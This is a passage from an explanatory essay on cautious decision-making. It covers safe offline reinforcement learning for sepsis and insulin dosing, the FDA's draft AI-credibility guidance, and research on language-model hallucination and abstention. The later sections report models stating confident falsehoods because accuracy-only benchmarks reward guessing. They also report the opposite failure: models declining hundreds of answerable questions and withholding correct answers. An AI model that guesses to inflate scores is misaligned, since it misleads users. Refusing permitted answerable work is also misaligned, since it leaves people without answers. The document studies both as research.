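Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from each treatment's estimated result, with a larger penalty for treatments that have fewer records, and choose the treatment with the highest reduced estimate. They don't require information about current practice. If the penalty is the Hoeffding margin, drug A scores 0.63, drug C 0.50 and drug B 0.22. Drug B would score higher than A after 14 patients with perfect outcomes. When decisions come in sequence, the program also uses the reduced estimates for later steps, so it avoids treatments that lead patients into states with few records.

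The size of the penalty is hard to choose. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues found that one such method worked well on average with a penalty of 0.003. At 0.002 or less, it behaved like the naive program. At 0.004 or more, it stayed in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data, instead of heading for the goal. A related method that planned for the worst case also stayed there. The equivalent in a hospital would be a program that keeps patients in well-documented states instead of making them better. Even at 0.003, some runs on small datasets were disastrous.

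### Algorithms that return "no solution found"

A program can also test its whole policy and decline to offer it. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed algorithms that let the user define a harm and set the largest acceptable probability, δ, of returning a solution that causes it.

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test.
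3. Use the second part to calculate a cautious upper limit on the candidate's harm.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is acceptable. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues tested their new algorithm on a simulated person with diabetes, whose policy set the insulin dose before each meal. They counted a policy change as harmful if it increased low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A standard algorithm often proposed such changes, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The new algorithm kept the original policy until it had enough data to support a change, which took between one and five months' worth. It never increased low blood sugar in 200 trials, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. They did not intend it for direct clinical use.

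The probability δ limits how often the test accepts a harmful policy. As with COMPOSER's test for unfamiliar patients, the share of accepted policies that are harmful also depends on how common harmful policies are among the candidates, so starting with plausible candidates matters as much as using a strict test.

Choosing insulin doses is also an easier problem than treating sepsis. Each day gives a separate result after a few decisions, so a few months provide many usable records. Treating a sepsis patient may involve 20 decisions before a single result, survival or death. With an effective sample size of 25, a safety test of this kind would usually return "no solution found", which would be correct.

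### When current practice is bad

All these methods can preserve bad practice, because they require evidence for changing a treatment but none for continuing it. This objection is serious in sepsis, where a program that defaults to current practice may be following habit. Peake and Macdonald (2026), introducing the ARISE FLUIDS trial, write that the best early treatment for septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, is unknown. Doctors have good reasons both for giving more fluid and for starting vasopressors early.

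Laroche and colleagues measured this disadvantage on randomly generated problems. When the existing policy was poor, the naive program did better than theirs on small datasets, and their program caught up only on larger ones. When the existing policy was very good, only their program avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. So the case for copying current practice depends on how good that practice is, which the hospital may not know.

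Kallus (2024) argues in *CSPI-MT* that weak safety tests make programs revert to current practice too often, and proposes a more powerful test that can examine several candidate rules while controlling the error rate. Laroche and colleagues also tried a version of their method that can use a rare treatment less often than doctors do, but never more often. This version lost the formal guarantee but usually performed better, because it could drop treatments that seemed to do badly. Its advantage disappeared when the data came from random actions, because it relies on rare choices being worse than common ones.

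No method can find a good treatment from hospital records if doctors never tried it. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limit and suggest using the records to identify which of the doctors' own decisions worked best. That could help a great deal where doctors disagree, because the records then include several treatments for similar patients. Going further requires new evidence. Some agents can collect it by learning while they act, but a hospital needs a trial with patients' consent.

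### Clinical evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies use more hospitals but still rely mainly on old records. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor. Their data covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to Lesnick's review for the medical website JournalFeed, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. Patients treated as the model advised had 19% lower adjusted odds of dying in hospital.

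Given those percentages, the model and the doctors could have agreed on whether to give the drug at all for at most 44% of patients. The comparison also has the weakness that Gottesman and colleagues identified, because patients whose doctors agreed with the model may have differed from the others in ways the adjustment missed. Lesnick found the study interesting but not a reason to change his practice. *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that using vasopressin earlier in septic shock does not lower mortality. That finding makes it less likely that simply starting earlier helps, though a rule that picks the right moment for each patient still might.

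The evidence for VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, is similar. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) explains that patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in one hospital's data and 3.1 more in another's, but nobody had assigned those patients to receive the recommended care. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, designed their method to avoid overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluation, but they too tested it only by simulation on past records.

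The AI Clinician has moved closer to clinical use. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes an observational study that was still enrolling patients in April 2026. Such a study can show whether the software works with live data and how often doctors would disagree with it, but not whether following it saves lives.

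If the policy really cut deaths from 16% to 8%, as originally estimated, a randomised trial of about 500 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To have the same chance of detecting a more believable fall, from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 12,000 patients.

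## How the US drug regulator decides how much evidence a model needs

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has to judge whether there is enough evidence that a model works before a company uses its output to support a new drug. This evidence is about the model as a whole, not about a single patient. The FDA drew on more than 500 drug submissions with AI components when it first proposed a method for doing this in January 2025. Its drug centre's count had passed 800 by that December, as Eglovitch reported in *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity* (2025).

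FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out the method. It covers models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models used for drug discovery or office work such as drafting documents. FDA issued it as a draft for comment. It was still a draft in July 2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version would only recommend the method, so a company could use another that satisfies the law.

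FDA has not revised the draft, but in January 2026 it published ten general principles developed with its European counterpart. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists these principles beside the draft. The agency's drug centre also plans separate guidance on AI in drug manufacturing, according to FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026).

### Credibility for one stated use

FDA defines credibility as trust in a model's performance in a particular "context of use". A company establishes that trust by collecting evidence. Credibility here is a judgment about whether a model is good enough for one job, unlike an actuary's credibility weight, which is a number for how much a record should count. A model that predicts side effects might be credible for choosing who gets an extra blood test, but not for choosing who leaves hospital.

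The method has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model does and what other evidence will bear on the answer.
3. Rate the model's risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing credibility, in proportion to that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

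FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with its staff before they carry the plan out. In practice, the company and FDA would use that discussion to settle how much evidence is enough.

### Influence and consequence

Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely a bad result would be if the decision were wrong. A company has to rate the consequence without considering how it will use the model, so it can't lower that rating because a person will check the output, though the check may lower the influence rating. FDA adapted this part of the method from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices.

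The FDA illustrates the ratings with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, though some were at low risk. The company wants to send low-risk participants home, using a model to identify them from their laboratory values and other characteristics.

Drug B is an injection that comes in multi-dose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI camera system to check the fill level of every vial. An underfilled vial can lead to medication errors, for example if somebody has to combine two vials to make up a dose. Staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials before releasing a batch.

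| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who can go home after a dose? | Does each vial hold the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Measured sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The consequence is high in both examples, so they differ in risk only because of influence. They are therefore a poor guide to cases where an error matters less. The consequence scale is also coarse, since it gives an underfilled vial the same rating as a reaction that could kill somebody at home.

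Whether the sample lowers the camera's influence depends on the fault. Suppose staff measure 50 vials from a batch of 10,000. If a badly set filling machine underfills a tenth of the batch, the sample will almost certainly include an underfilled vial, so the low rating for the camera's influence is fair. But if an intermittent fault underfills only 50 vials, the chance of sampling one is 22%. The camera is then the only real safeguard, and the low rating is hard to defend.

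Model risk is harder to rate when one model uses another's output. If two models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time. ACRO (2025), which represents companies that run clinical trials, points out that the draft does not specify whether to rate such models separately or together. ACRO wants companies to choose and explain their choice. That seems reasonable only if FDA checks the explanation. Otherwise, a company could pick whichever approach gives the lower rating.

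### What Drug A's company would have to show

Neither example goes beyond step 3 because, according to FDA, the right tests depend on the details of each development programme. For the later steps, FDA gives only a general list of what a company should do. The company should describe the model, how it was built and its training data. It should test the model on independent data, perhaps from a different trial, and report its performance with confidence intervals. If a person will act on the output, the company should test the person and the model together.

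FDA may request very little of this for some low-risk models. For a high-risk model, it may request everything on the list and more, and it expects stricter performance criteria. Drug A's company should therefore prepare for the full list. Drug B's company would get a request somewhere in between, but FDA does not specify what it would include.

Some invented numbers show how thin the evidence for Drug A could be. Suppose the company holds back one earlier trial for testing, and 20 of the trial's 400 participants had the reaction. The model labels 240 participants low-risk, and one of those 240 had the reaction.

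The model caught 19 of the 20 reactions, or 95%, but with so few reactions the 95% confidence interval runs from 75% to nearly 100%. Among the people it would have sent home, 0.4% had the reaction, with a confidence interval reaching up to 2.3%. If the company sent 600 people home in a new study, it should expect two or three reactions outside hospital, but the true rate could be high enough to produce about 14.

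Asking for intervals is a good way to expose thin evidence that a figure of 95% alone would not show. But FDA sets no limit on how high the upper end may be. The company could derive one from the consequences of error, as Chow did for character readers. If the company and FDA agreed that a reaction at home is 500 times as bad as an unneeded night in hospital, the model should send people home only when their risk is below 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the average rate among those people is below 0.2%, the company would need about 1,500 low-risk test participants, none of whom had a reaction.

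Few trials are that large. Drug B's manufacturer can test its model much more easily, by underfilling a few thousand vials and counting how many the camera catches. Nobody can cause dangerous reactions just to test a model. Requiring more evidence for riskier models is right in principle, but here the riskier model is also the one for which evidence is harder to get.

### When the evidence falls short

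FDA lists five options if the company or the agency finds that a model's credibility is not well enough established for its risk. For Drug A, they might work like this:

- **Add other evidence, which lowers the model's influence.** A doctor could also have to judge each participant low-risk before anyone goes home.
- **Test more rigorously, or add development data.** The company could bring in records from another trial.
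- **Add controls that reduce the risk.** Participants who go home could wear a monitor and stay close to a hospital.
- **Change the modelling approach.** A simpler model might do better with only a few dozen reactions to learn from.
- **Reject or revise the context of use.** The model could decide who gets extra checks in hospital instead of who leaves.

If none of these is enough, everybody stays for 24 hours as before. That fallback is safe, but it means about 600 extra nights in hospital in the study above.

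Adding development data may improve the model, but only more test data narrows the confidence interval. Lowering the model's influence reduces the evidence the company needs without adding to knowledge about the model. If the doctor sees the model's label and nearly always agrees with it, the label still determines the decision, although the model's influence is formally lower. Clinicians relied on an AI's wrong predictions in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Testing the doctor and the model together would reveal this problem. ACRO asked FDA for real examples of human oversight that had worked.

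### Should there be a pass mark?

FDA received more than 100 comments on the draft, as Al-Faruque reported in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (2025). ACRO praised the flexible approach. BIO, a lobby group for biotechnology companies, wanted FDA to go further and exempt models with little or no risk from the written plan and report. This exemption would save work, but a company would still have to complete the first three steps to show that its model qualified.

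CHPA (2025), which represents makers of over-the-counter medicines, asked for tiers of risk with examples of each, and for rules on which changes to a model require new tests. It also asked for thresholds for "performance drift", meaning how far a model's accuracy may fall before the company has to act. This came closest to a request for numbers, although CHPA did not propose any. According to Al-Faruque, the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy wanted FDA to clarify which risks count, because the agency's examples cover harm to patients but not harm to the information behind a decision. For instance, a model that misreads tumour scans could make a useless drug look effective without injuring anyone in the trial.

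The two camps overlap. ACRO praised flexibility, but it also asked for anonymised cases of models that had passed and failed, to show what "good" looks like.

Tala Fakhouri, who helped develop the guidance, has come to a similar view. She worked on AI policy at FDA and then moved to Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug makers. In *A former AI regulator, now in industry*, Trang (2026) reports her saying that FDA meant the guidance to be flexible, but that companies read it as conservatively as possible because they fear inspections. Fakhouri now urges her former colleagues to publish more examples.

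In one of Fakhouri's examples, a large drug company wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to translate a program from one programming language to another. Older FDA guidance on software, last updated in 2002, led companies to prove that a tool works the same way every time, with screenshots of every click. Fakhouri called this approach "insane" for a tool whose output varies, but says that companies' lawyers often recommend it just in case. It would be more useful to check that the translated program gives the same results as the original. FDA's drug centre has since added guidance on checking AI-based software to its plans (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

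A standard without numbers also depends heavily on who applies it. Fakhouri told Trang that some FDA divisions are more risk-averse than others, even when the technology is no riskier. Fakhouri also said the agency has lost experienced staff, who tend to be more comfortable using their judgment. Two companies with equally good evidence could therefore get different decisions from the FDA.

FDA is right not to set one pass mark for every model. Catching 95% of cases might be far from enough for Drug A but acceptable for a model that sorts routine reports for a person to read. A universal figure would be at least as arbitrary as the insurers' 1,082 claims. But that doesn't justify leaving a pass mark out of a plan. FDA could ask each company to state its own before testing, and to derive it from the harm an error would do, as in the calculation for Drug A. Committing in advance would stop a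 company from trying several cut-offs on the test data and reporting the one that looked best. If FDA then published anonymised pass marks, later companies could use them as targets.

### After a model passes

A model that passes can still become unreliable. If Drug B's manufacturer switched to darker glass vials, the camera's old test results might no longer apply. FDA recommends that manufacturers monitor a model's performance and plan how often to check it and what would trigger a new test. The plan's level of detail should again match the risk. CHPA's request for drift thresholds concerned this stage, when a manufacturer may have to decide within days whether a fall in accuracy is serious.

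A good average result also doesn't settle what to do about an unusual person. A participant in the Drug A study might have weaker kidneys than anyone in the earlier trials, and the model could still label them low-risk. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on drug development, asked FDA to clarify how companies should handle missing and out-of-bounds data, according to Al-Faruque. The draft already gives companies one option, which is to write the limits of their test data into the context of use, so that anyone outside those limits spends the 24 hours in hospital whatever the model predicts.

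## Language models: answering or saying "I don't know"

A drug company can restrict its model to patients like those in its test data, but a chatbot's users can ask it about anything. The language model behind the chatbot therefore has to recognise for itself which questions it lacks the evidence to answer, and it often fails. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

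Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a fuller version of the analysis in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They trace the guessing to both stages of a model's training. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text (pretraining), and the developer then adjusts it to be more useful and accurate (post-training). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

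### Why a model guesses a birthday

Suppose a model's training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthdays it states only once. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. A new birthday question from the same source is much like the removed statement, so about 20% of new questions should be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what is missing from a sample.

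Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help with these questions. A model that guesses a date will be right about one time in 365, which means close to 20% of all its birthday answers will be wrong. The number of birthdays that appear only once in the text shows how many the text left out. The model may still get those birthdays right, because it can memorise a fact it has seen once.

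The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but pretraining doesn't teach it to do so more often than the writers of its training text did. If those writers usually stated a date, a model that predicts the text well will also state one, even for people it has never read about. Kalai and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the training text contains no errors and many honest "I don't know"s.

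Their theorem puts a floor under the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated to the text. With s at 20%, δ at zero and 100 million examples, the floor is about 18%. With one million examples it is about 8%, and with 1,000 the formula gives no useful floor. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models come close to the floor, so nobody could raise it much.

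The birthday result is a special case of a link between writing statements and judging them. Any language model can serve as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. The share of the model's statements that are false is at least twice this judge's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones, apart from small corrections. On unseen birthdays the judge can only guess, so its error rate is about 50% and nearly everything the model writes about them is false. On spelling the judge is almost always right, which is why models seldom misspell words.

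The theorem fits the fact that language models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since their training text repeats every capital many times. They have also often invented books and articles, which the theorem doesn't explain because publications usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

The minimum error rate applies only to a model that still matches its training text. Post-training can teach a model to decline, and a model that always declined would make no errors. The theorem therefore explains why models start out guessing, but not why they still guess after post-training.

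### Tests that give no credit for declining

Developers compare models on public tests, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench rates replies to real users' requests out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer could still outscore an honest refusal.

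Two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. The next table gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8% of questions and o4-mini on 20.2%. So o4-mini had led because it guessed more often, not because it knew more.

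### Charging for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the question. A right answer earns one point, declining to answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%.

If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which equals (p − t)/(1 − t).

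The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t, the target. At a target of 75%, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. An answer with a 70% chance has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2 points, so the model should decline. The target is a version of Chow's rule for character-recognition machines, in which the costs of an error and a rejection determine the threshold. In the new version, the system under test is given the costs and is supposed to adjust to them.

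Kalai and colleagues tested whether this scoring would reward a simple safeguard, in which a model answers the same question twice and declines to give either answer if they don't agree. They used SimpleQA and four leading models of late 2025.

| | Accuracy, no target stated | With the safeguard | Score at a stated 50% target | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
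| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score at the 50% target, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. The safeguard also helped when models were told to guess even if unsure, but for that case the researchers used a different check, which picks the better of the two answers. That improvement is due as much to the new check as to the scoring.

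Stating the target helped even without the safeguard. When Kalai and colleagues deducted one point per error without telling the models, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When the question stated the penalty, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Grok 4 scored 0.22. Three of the four models also declined more often each time the target rose, and the fourth did so with one exception. But at targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question.

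### Knowing the chance of being right

To meet a target, a model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right, a tendency to decline rather than guess, and the ability to adjust its cut-off when the target changes. A model can have any of these without the others, and the number of refusals alone doesn't show which is missing.

Language models have some ability to estimate whether they will answer correctly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and three other models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were far too high, but after a correction fitted on 1,000 other questions, they differed from its actual accuracy by about five percentage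 points on average. When the researchers then let GPT-4o decline to answer, this confidence was a far better predictor of whether it did than the question's difficulty was.

They also showed that a model's confidence causes it to answer or decline. In Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they found the pattern of internal activity that separates confident answers from doubtful ones, and added or subtracted it while the model worked. Gemma declined 7% of questions when they added the pattern at full strength and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

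A good confidence estimate should also fall when the evidence gets worse. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, with 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first received up to 18 frames of each video, then only six. Its median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and its average fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Ortiz concludes that the model fails to detect when it lacks the information to answer.

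The data support a weaker conclusion. Losing two-thirds of the frames raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so most questions were still answerable and a steep fall in confidence would have been a mistake. With a confidence threshold of 0.71, about 9% of the system's answers were wrong in both conditions. The threshold worked as intended, because the system answered fewer questions when frames were missing (54% instead of 64%). In Ortiz's example of overconfidence, the model wrongly described how one dog was holding another down, but its confidence had dropped from 1.00 to 0.70, just low enough for the system to withhold the answer at that threshold.

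Better evidence for Ortiz's view comes from a test in which the model saw only the first half of each video. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, while the average probability it gave to its chosen answer fell only from 0.87 to 0.86. So the model was moderately overconfident about what it had missed, though a five-point drop on 300 questions is weak evidence.

### Wording moves refusals more than the target does

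Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a target, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the target rose, but it didn't switch from answering to declining at the right point. When its measured confidence was 80%, it was already declining half the time at a target of 46%, though it should have answered at any target below 80%.

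In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a language model given a target of 10% declined to answer 47% of questions. The likeliest of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, which is above the target, so a model that followed the target would never decline. The instructions may partly explain this, because they described declining as asking an all-knowing adviser for help, which makes it reasonable to decline often.

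The prompt written for GPT-4o hardly ever made Gemma decline to answer until the target reached 80%, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Gemma's results therefore show what it can do with favourable wording, which an ordinary user may not find.

Moon's November study directly measured the effect of wording. It tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using Kalai and colleagues' wording of the target. In half of the tests, Moon added a one-line instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The next table shows the average share of 500 questions that the models declined to answer.

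| | Target 50% | Target 75% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Target and added line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line more than tripled refusals at every target, while raising the target barely changed them or slightly reduced them. Someone who compared only the 20% with the 91% might think the second set of models was obeying a strict target.

The models were also inconsistent on individual questions. A model that declines a question at a target of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless changing the target changes the model's confidence in its answer. Without the added line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version broke it on 40%.

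Moon then removed the need for the model to judge its own answer. The model saw its answer with a stated chance of being correct, such as 70%, and had to decide whether to give it. In that case, it should give the answer at a target of 50% and decline at 90%. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly as told and 0 means ignoring the target, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. This score somewhat overstates the failure, because a gradual response also lowers it. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the target from 50% to 90% increased their refusals by only about three percentage points.

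These results don't extend to the strongest models. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the target, and in three of Moon's model families the larger model responded more in the test with stated chances. This insensitivity may disappear as models get larger, but it isn't safe to assume that the small models companies run on their own machines are free of it.

### Training the model or checking its answers

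A developer can train a model to obey targets, or leave it unchanged and have a separate checking program decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches in October, using Qwen3-14B. They asked 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 500 questions from NQ-Open, which the checking programs had not seen in training. For a target t, their scale gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so the same answers are worth giving as before. The table averages the results for targets of 65% and 85%.

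| | TriviaQA score | Questions answered | Errors among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 |
| Model's own confidence, corrected | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 |
| Trained checker | +0.042 | 31% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The trained checker is a copy of the model that learned from 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer is right. On TriviaQA, it let through more answers than the model's own corrected confidence did, with fewer errors among them. It also scored a random right answer above a random wrong one 85% of the time, compared with 78% for the original model. Training all three checkers took less than two hours in total, compared with nearly 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs.

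Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious but hardly taught it to follow the target. Raising the target from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points. The reduction was 2.2 points in a control version trained with the same penalty for errors at every target. Terven and colleagues point to a flaw in the training signal. The method samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If none of the replies declines to answer, a higher target lowers all the scores equally, so it doesn't change what the model learns.

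Moon had mixed results with a different kind of training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on examples at targets of 50% and 90% answered 17% of questions at a target of 30% but 31% at 50%, when it should have answered fewer at the stricter target. Training at four targets corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding an instruction to keep replies to a few words made it answer 93% of questions at the 75% target.

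It is safer to have a program apply the target than to leave that to the model. In Moon's tests, a program compared each answer's corrected confidence with the target and showed only the answers above it. The small models then answered 46% of questions at a target of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Under this arrangement, raising the target can never increase the number of answers, regardless of the prompt.

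Neither checking method worked well on unfamiliar questions. In Terven and colleagues' test, every system did worse on NQ-Open than a program that always declines to answer. This was partly because the marking counted right answers as wrong if they didn't match the expected wording. After a partial review by hand, the trained checker's score rose from −0.012 to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether the checker helps. Moon found the same weakness after correcting confidence scores using TriviaQA and applying the correction to PopQA, whose questions range from famous to obscure subjects. At a target of 75%, the program showed answers to 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had declined them all. A company therefore has to correct the confidence scores using questions like those its own users ask.

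### Questions with missing information

Some questions cannot be answered no matter how much one knows, such as a sum with a number missing. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones may lack context, have an unclear purpose, rest on a false premise, depend on out-of-date information, or ask about something unknown or subjective. The researchers reported that reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, fail on such questions.

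*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The study compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of six model families on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 school maths problems, some of which lacked a necessary number. The prompt warned that information might be missing. The ordinary versions were better at declining unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, and the reasoning versions were worse.

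The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their working, but then continued anyway, sometimes by estimating the number themselves. For instance, if a question left out how many students a campus had, a model might calculate with a common figure.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small reasoning models with a reward for right answers and right refusals, minus a penalty for any reasoning that continued after the model had identified the gap. The models' refusals improved by about 15 percentage points, according to the headline figure, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. The same reward without the penalty also improved refusals and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points. The failure that AbstentionBench found therefore seems to come from how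 developers reward reasoning models, and they can largely train it away. The study doesn't show whether the improvement extends to questions from other sources, because its training and test questions came from the same two collections.

Models sometimes also answer when the documents a user supplies don't contain the answer. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave open models 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, each with a packet of evidence. In one test, the researchers left only unrelated passages in the packets. The models and a multi-step procedure still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been right, because a model can remember a well-known claim from training, but the packets didn't support them.

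When given the relevant evidence, the larger models made the opposite mistake. They declined to decide much more often than the smaller ones, and were no more accurate when they did decide. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while one from the same family with 27 billion judged only 156 correctly.

### Measuring how often a model guesses

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures each model's "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

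The rate ignores the questions a model gets right, so it can't show which model is more useful. On the SimpleQA figures above, o4-mini's rate would be 97% and GPT-5-mini's 25%, although the two models had similar amounts of knowledge. In other pairs, the model that guesses more may also have more knowledge.

The next table uses two invented models to show how much this matters. Model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest. Model B answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest.

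| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no charge for errors | Score at 50% target | Score at 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60 | 36 | −12 |
| Model B | 40 | 3 | 57 | 40 | 37 | 31 |

A user who can quickly spot a wrong answer should prefer A. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are about equal, and if it does three times as much harm, B is far better. The questions a knowledgeable model gets wrong or declines are also usually harder than those a weaker model gets wrong or declines, so the two rates are not measured on the same questions. A buyer needs to know how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined.

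### What too many refusals cost

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o answered 637 of the 1,000 questions correctly and 363 incorrectly when it had to choose an option. When they let it decline and urged it to be careful, it declined 566, answered 300 correctly and answered 134 incorrectly. Declining therefore removed 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. That ratio corresponds to a target of about 60%.

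Needless refusals lose points even when the target is high. At 75%, declining a question that the model would get right 95% of the time loses 0.8 points on average. Answering one that it would get right half the time loses 1 point, which is not much worse. But a needless refusal is harder to notice than a false answer, because someone has to check what the model would have said. Moon checked this for one small model. At a 50% target with the added line, the model declined 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 150 right answers.

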